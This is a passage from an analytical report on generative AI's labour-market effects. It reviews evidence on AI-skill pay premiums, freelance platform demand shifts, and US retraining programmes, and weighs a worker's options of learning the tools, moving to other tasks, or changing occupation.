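Most of these premiums are for people who can build AI. Lightcast's list covers machine learning and the techniques behind AI models, and an insurer that asks for these skills probably wants someone to train a model that spots fraudulent claims. That job takes years of study. A claims clerk who drafts letters with ChatGPT has a different skill, and the 23 percent premium is very weak evidence of what that skill is worth. The next table compares the estimates.

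| Source | What counts as an AI skill | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, adverts worldwide, 2025 | Machine learning, prompting and other listed AI skills | 62%, not adjusted for education or experience |
| Bone and colleagues, British adverts, 2018 to 2024 | Listed AI and machine learning skills | 23% |
| Xiang, Chinese adverts, 2016 to 2025 | AI and machine learning | 1.1% to 44%, depending on the method |
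| Fleck and colleagues, German employers' choices, 2025 | Prompting | 2% to 2.5% |

The German estimate comes closest to the skill that most workers are told to learn. It is based on what employers said they would pay, and people usually overstate their willingness to pay in such surveys, so the true figure may well be lower. On a salary of €40,000, a 2 percent premium is worth €800 a year and a 23 percent premium €9,200.

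Workers can earn a small premium for prompting skill while pay falls across their occupation. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) associate moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure among American occupations with a decline of 8.7 percent in advertised pay and 10.8 percent in starting pay. If the decline in advertised pay took a $50,000 salary down to about $45,600, a 2.5 percent premium for prompting skill would recover about $1,100 of the $4,400 lost.

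### Whether the premium will last

Skills that take years to learn should keep their pay premium longer than a claim on a CV. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence set out a theory of why employers believe some claims and not others. A signal such as a degree is informative if it is harder to get for people who lack the ability it stands for. Generative AI weakens such signals by making them easy to produce. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes this as a problem for anyone who screens applicants, since the software can generate much of the material that employers use to judge expertise.

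Claims to be good with AI are especially easy to make. If 20 of 100 applicants use the tools well and only those 20 say so, an employer can believe every claim. If half of the other 80 also say so, only a third of the 60 claims are true. Once all 100 say so, a fifth of the claims are true, which is what the employer would have assumed without them. By then a CV without the claim would stand out, and Stephany and colleagues think the penalty for lacking AI skills may grow as more hiring managers use the tools.

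In the autumn of 2025, recruiters rewarded an unsupported claim of AI skills about as well as a certificate, so either this process hadn't gone far or they hadn't noticed it. Perhaps they took the claim as a sign that someone keeps up with new technology. That would also explain why the German firms that weren't considering AI still slightly preferred applicants who could write prompts. Both reasons for rewarding the claim weaken once every applicant makes it.

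Certificates would solve the problem only if they were hard for unskilled people to get. A short online course is easy to complete, and recruiters seem to have given the LinkedIn certificates little weight for that reason. A more reliable check is to give applicants a task and watch them use the tools, and recruiters who use AI themselves can judge this better. Such a test would also show who notices wrong output.

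Demand for people who can build AI is still growing quickly. PwC found that job adverts asking for AI skills rose by 69 percent in 2025, while all job adverts rose by 9 percent. But the pay premium for AI skills depends on conditions in the technology industry. Bone and colleagues found that advertised pay for AI jobs in Britain dipped between early 2022 and mid-2023, when technology firms were laying people off. They also cite research on 25,000 knowledge workers in which the premium for a skill fell as more people offered it.

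For people who only use the tools, Fleck and colleagues expect employers to add prompting to the list of things they already require.

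## Freelancers and retraining programmes

Experiments with CVs test how employers respond to a claim of new skills, but the applicants are invented and never do the work. To study real people who changed their skills or their field, researchers have used records from online freelance platforms and the US government's job training programmes. Neither freelancers nor trainees are typical of office workers, but the records cover what they did before and after a change and, in some cases, what they earned.

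### What clients stopped and started buying

On a platform such as Upwork, a client posts a project, freelancers apply and the client picks one. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, analysed more than three million postings on a leading platform, from before and after ChatGPT's release. They grouped the postings by the skills clients asked for, which gave 116 clusters, such as blog writing or German translation. With the help of GPT-4o, they then sorted the clusters into three categories:

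- Substitutable (12 clusters): someone with no expertise could use an LLM to do the job about as well as a freelancer.
- Complementary (59 clusters): a non-expert could not, but an expert could do the job in half the time with an LLM.
- Unaffected (45 clusters): an LLM would save even an expert less than half the time.

The labels are based only on what ChatGPT could do when it came out. Teutloff and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with the unaffected clusters as the comparison group. Postings in the three categories had moved roughly in parallel before the release. Up to August 2023, postings for substitutable work fell by 24 percent relative to unaffected work.

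Part of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group, where postings rose by 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 17 from 24 to put the actual fall in substitutable postings at 7 percent. But the two changes multiply (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89), so the fall was closer to 11 percent.

| Type of work | Change in postings relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
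| Writing about property for sale | −52% |
| Translation between Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog writing | −20% |
| Machine learning | +24% or +29% (the paper gives both) |
| AI chatbots | +179% |

Estimates for single clusters are noisy, and Teutloff and colleagues advise readers to trust only the most extreme ones. Complementary work as a whole did not change significantly, because growth in chatbot and machine learning work offset declines elsewhere. But postings for novices in complementary work fell by about 15 percent relative to unaffected work. This suggests that newcomers can't count on doing well simply because AI makes them faster. A client's own junior staff can use AI too, so the client may not need a junior freelancer.

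Competition for the remaining work also grew. Based on the regressions, a typical substitutable posting attracted about 20 applicants before ChatGPT and about 27 afterwards. Most of the increase came from the drop in postings, not from more people applying.

Other studies have found falls of a similar size. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million postings in which demand for easily automated work fell by 21 percent relative to demand for manual work.

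A more recent paper, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork, across 63 categories of work. In 43 of them, the share of Upwork postings between 2023 and 2025 either fell where ChatGPT use was heavy or rose where it was light. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Another 14 categories lost share even though people seldom use ChatGPT for them, so AI is not the only thing that changed what clients buy. Chin and her colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, and their figures are descriptive, with no comparison group.

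Categories of freelance work that are safe from AI can become unsafe. Teutloff and colleagues classed much of web development as complementary to ChatGPT, based on the 2022 version. In the year to the first half of 2026, web development's share on Upwork fell by about two percentage points, the largest drop of any category, while mobile development's share rose by slightly more.

### Freelancers who changed their work

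A study of Upwork by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, reported by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that freelancers in exposed occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs and earned 5 percent less after ChatGPT's release. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have fared worse.

Some freelancers responded by moving into programming, according to *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tracked freelancers on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. Programming jobs on the platform paid $345 on average and other jobs $239, and ChatGPT could now write code for people who had never learned to. Freelancers whose usual work was more exposed moved more, and those who moved gained economically.

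But the movers were mostly freelancers who already had high ratings and high earnings per application, so some of their gain may be due to ability rather than the move. Demand for programming, the work they moved into, also fell about as much as demand for other exposed work. Fewer freelancers left programming, so competition grew fastest there, which hurt the existing programmers.

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026), in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, also found that exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and applied for higher-value contracts, but in their data highly skilled freelancers were less likely to move. The two teams define skill differently, which may explain why their results differ. Liu and colleagues used ratings and earnings per application, which probably pick out people who are good at winning work of any kind. Yiu and colleagues, according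 to Knowledge at Wharton, used the skill level a freelancer's past jobs required, and a specialist has more to lose by leaving a field.

Knowledge at Wharton, which describes an earlier version, also reports a shift towards cheaper contracts in fields such as software, so the finding about contract value is less secure than the finding that people changed fields. People who apply for bigger contracts also may not win them.

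Earnings seem to have recovered for freelancers who moved into programming, at least up to August 2023. There is no good evidence that they recovered for exposed freelancers as a group. Total earnings held steady on the platform that Yiu and colleagues studied, but a steady total can include large losses for translators offset by gains for others.

Evidence on freelancers who added AI skills without changing fields is weaker. Upwork's own 2026 index, reported in Allwork.Space's *Skilled Freelancing Jumps 36% as AI Rewards Expertise Over Routine Work* (2026), found that freelancers who use AI earned 34 percent more an hour than those who don't, with large differences between types of work. The comparison doesn't correct for selection, so freelancers who use AI may have already earned more before adopting it. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price postings related to AI had budgets about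 52 percent higher than other postings in the same category and month. Those projects combine tasks in less common ways and may be broader, so a higher budget doesn't mean higher pay for the same work.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) covers 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 21 who used generative AI, 13 said it was replacing human work, compared with three of the nine who didn't use it. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. That speed helps the first designer to use AI, but clients can use it too.

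Freelancers who do learn new skills with AI lack a credible way to show clients what they can do, a problem that *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) calls "invisible competencies". *From Producing to Validating* argues that freelancers who rely on AI to survive will stop learning in depth, which would make them even easier to replace. This is plausible given the experiments on learning with AI, but it has not been measured.

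### Why platforms react sooner than employers

About half of the projects that Teutloff and colleagues studied were due to last three weeks or less, and the fall in substitutable work came almost entirely from these. A client who no longer needs a writer doesn't post another project, but an employer has to dismiss the writer or wait for them to leave, and may keep them for the other parts of the job. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* argues that conventional employment statistics may miss the early effects of AI.

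The same features limit how far the results apply to salaried work. A project on a platform usually has a clear deliverable, and the client has already separated it from the rest of the business, which makes it what Garicano and colleagues call a weak bundle. A staff writer also sits in meetings, knows which claims the legal department will reject and remembers why last year's campaign failed.

A freelancer can lose a project without a job being lost. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) points out that most platform studies don't observe the firms that post the work. A company that stops buying product descriptions may have given the task to an employee who uses a chatbot and is now more useful to the company.

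Platform studies are therefore a better guide to which tasks clients will stop paying for than to how many salaried workers will lose their jobs. The payroll data fit this reading, since employers have mostly slowed hiring instead of cutting staff. The ILO's evidence review, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), likewise found that large-scale job losses remained limited in May 2026.

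### Retraining after a layoff

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main US programme for retraining workers, pays for occupational courses, such as nursing or office software, and for help with job search. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, began with more than 1.6 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023. They paired trainees with similar people from the same broad occupational group who had received only job search help, and kept the 108,215 spells with full records and a suitable match. They then compared earnings within each pair over the three quarters after the programme.

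Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more a quarter than their matches, in 2010 prices, or roughly 14 percent. Those from less exposed occupations gained more. The matching isn't as good as random assignment, because caseworkers decide who gets training and may pick the people most likely to succeed. Reassuringly, the pairs had similar earnings before the programme, even though Hyman and colleagues didn't match them on earnings.

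Trainees who were aiming for a highly exposed, or "AI-intensive", occupation gained $1,039 a quarter, 29 percent less than the $1,470. An occupation counts as AI-intensive if it scores above the median on a measure of how well machine learning could do its tasks. Common ones among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Someone who took a course to become an office clerk counts as aiming for AI-intensive work even if the course never mentioned AI, so the gap is not a penalty for training in AI.

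The 29 percent figure also comes from comparing overlapping groups, since the $1,470 covers everyone who came from an exposed occupation, whatever they trained for next. It is decent evidence that people do better when they leave exposed work, but very weak evidence on whether learning to use the tools helps.

A later revision by Hyman and colleagues covers 1.9 million training spells up to 2024. Earnings gains for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to more courses that teach skills complementary to AI.

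In the first version, however, the gains came mostly from the years when employers were struggling to find staff. The researchers suggested that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally turn down. Hiring has since slowed, so someone who retrains in 2026 may gain less.

Most trainees in the sample had low incomes or had been laid off, and the main analysis includes only people who had earnings in every quarter. Dropping that restriction barely changed the gains. But only 22 percent of training records included the necessary occupation codes, and few of the trainees resemble the analysts and programmers who now top the exposure rankings.

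*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) is much less encouraging about the same programme. The study covers about 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. Where the records were good enough to tell, 27 percent of participants went back to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Most people's new jobs involved about as much routine work as their old ones. Wages rose for some, but people often enter a programme after an unusually bad spell, so their earnings might have recovered anyway.

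These results are compatible with Hyman's, because only about 5 percent of the participants received any training, and the rest mostly got help with job search. Training can benefit the few who get it even if the programme as a whole moves hardly anyone into safer work. Jacobs and Canedy also measured exposure to routine automation, not AI, so a move from a warehouse to an office would count as progress on their measure but raise the worker's exposure to AI.

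Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes did best, but apprenticeships made up only 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24. Older participants did worse, which fits Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index, where an older workforce lowers an occupation's score.

### Trials of AI training

In August 2025 the US Department of Labor encouraged states to spend WIOA money on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published an AI Literacy Framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor*. There is little evidence that this kind of AI training helps people find or keep a job.

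The consultants' lesson in prompting and Anand's experiment in self-teaching measured how well people did the work, but neither followed their pay or employment.

Three registered trials look beyond output, but their registry entries set out plans, not findings:

- In Switzerland, *Using Generative AI Well* assigns 74 schools, with about 2,200 pupils, to standard training in job applications either with or without a 90-minute workshop on generative AI. The outcomes include moves into apprenticeships.
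- In Massachusetts, Li and McDonough (2025), in *Generative AI, Digital Skills, and Mental Wellbeing*, add AI training to a basic digital course for disadvantaged people. They measure learning and wellbeing.
- Kelley (2025), in *Job Seekers' Beliefs and Labor Market Demand*, uses AI to help jobseekers understand their skills and find suitable careers, and measures how soon they find work and how long they keep it. This tests AI as a careers adviser and does not teach people to use it at work.

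The Swiss trial comes closest to testing whether learning the tools protects workers, though its pupils do not yet have an occupation. If it finds an effect, the reason may be better application letters rather than better work.

Training seems to increase the use of generative AI. Henseke found that workers in exposed occupations are more likely to have taken it up in European countries where workplace training is common, though the link isn't necessarily causal and concerns training in general, not courses in AI. Danish workers whose employers offered training also used chatbots more, with no detectable effect on pay.

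### Staying, moving or changing occupation

A copywriter who expects her marketing agency to need fewer copywriters could learn the AI tools and keep writing. She could also move to related work that AI does less well, such as producing video or running campaigns, or train for another occupation.

| Response | Most relevant evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the tools and stay | Upwork's index; the Danish comparison of users and non-users | Users earn 34% more an hour on Upwork; no effect on pay in Denmark | Upwork's figure doesn't remove selection, and neither source isolates shrinking occupations |
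| Move to a less exposed task | Liu and colleagues; Yiu and colleagues | Freelancers who moved into programming gained | The movers were mostly successful already, and the new field can become exposed |
| Change occupation | Hyman and colleagues | $1,470 more a quarter on average, rising to $3,000 in 2022–2024 | Low-paid workers, no random assignment, a strong job market |

Of the three options, learning the tools and staying has the least evidence of protecting a worker's job. It is also the easiest, because she can do it during working hours and still move later. If she works with AI every day, she will probably find out before her manager does which parts of her job it can do.

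Moving to a neighbouring task lets a copywriter keep most of what she knows. Danish chatbot users made a similar move into IT support. After image generators arrived, weaker designers on one crowdsourcing platform left and stronger ones took on more complex projects, according to research that Teutloff and colleagues cite. That is much more encouraging for a good copywriter than for an average one. The fall in web development's share on Upwork also suggests that she should choose a task she can do well, not just one that AI can't do yet.

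The gains from changing occupation are the best measured, but the costs come first. Trainees in Hyman's study stayed in the programme one to two quarters longer than people who only got help with job search. A worker on $44,000 a year who gives up one quarter's pay to retrain loses $11,000. She needs seven and a half quarters of work to earn that back if she gains $1,470 a quarter, and fewer than four if she gains $3,000. If she trains for another highly exposed occupation and gains $1,039, she needs more than ten. These figures assume that the gain lasts, but Hyman and colleagues measured earnings for only three quarters.

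Time and savings therefore matter as much as the size of the gain. A 30-year-old with a year's savings can afford to wait two years to break even. The 58-year-old clerk in Frankfort, with $2,000 in the bank and perhaps seven working years left, would need training that pays a wage from the start, such as an apprenticeship, and few of those exist.
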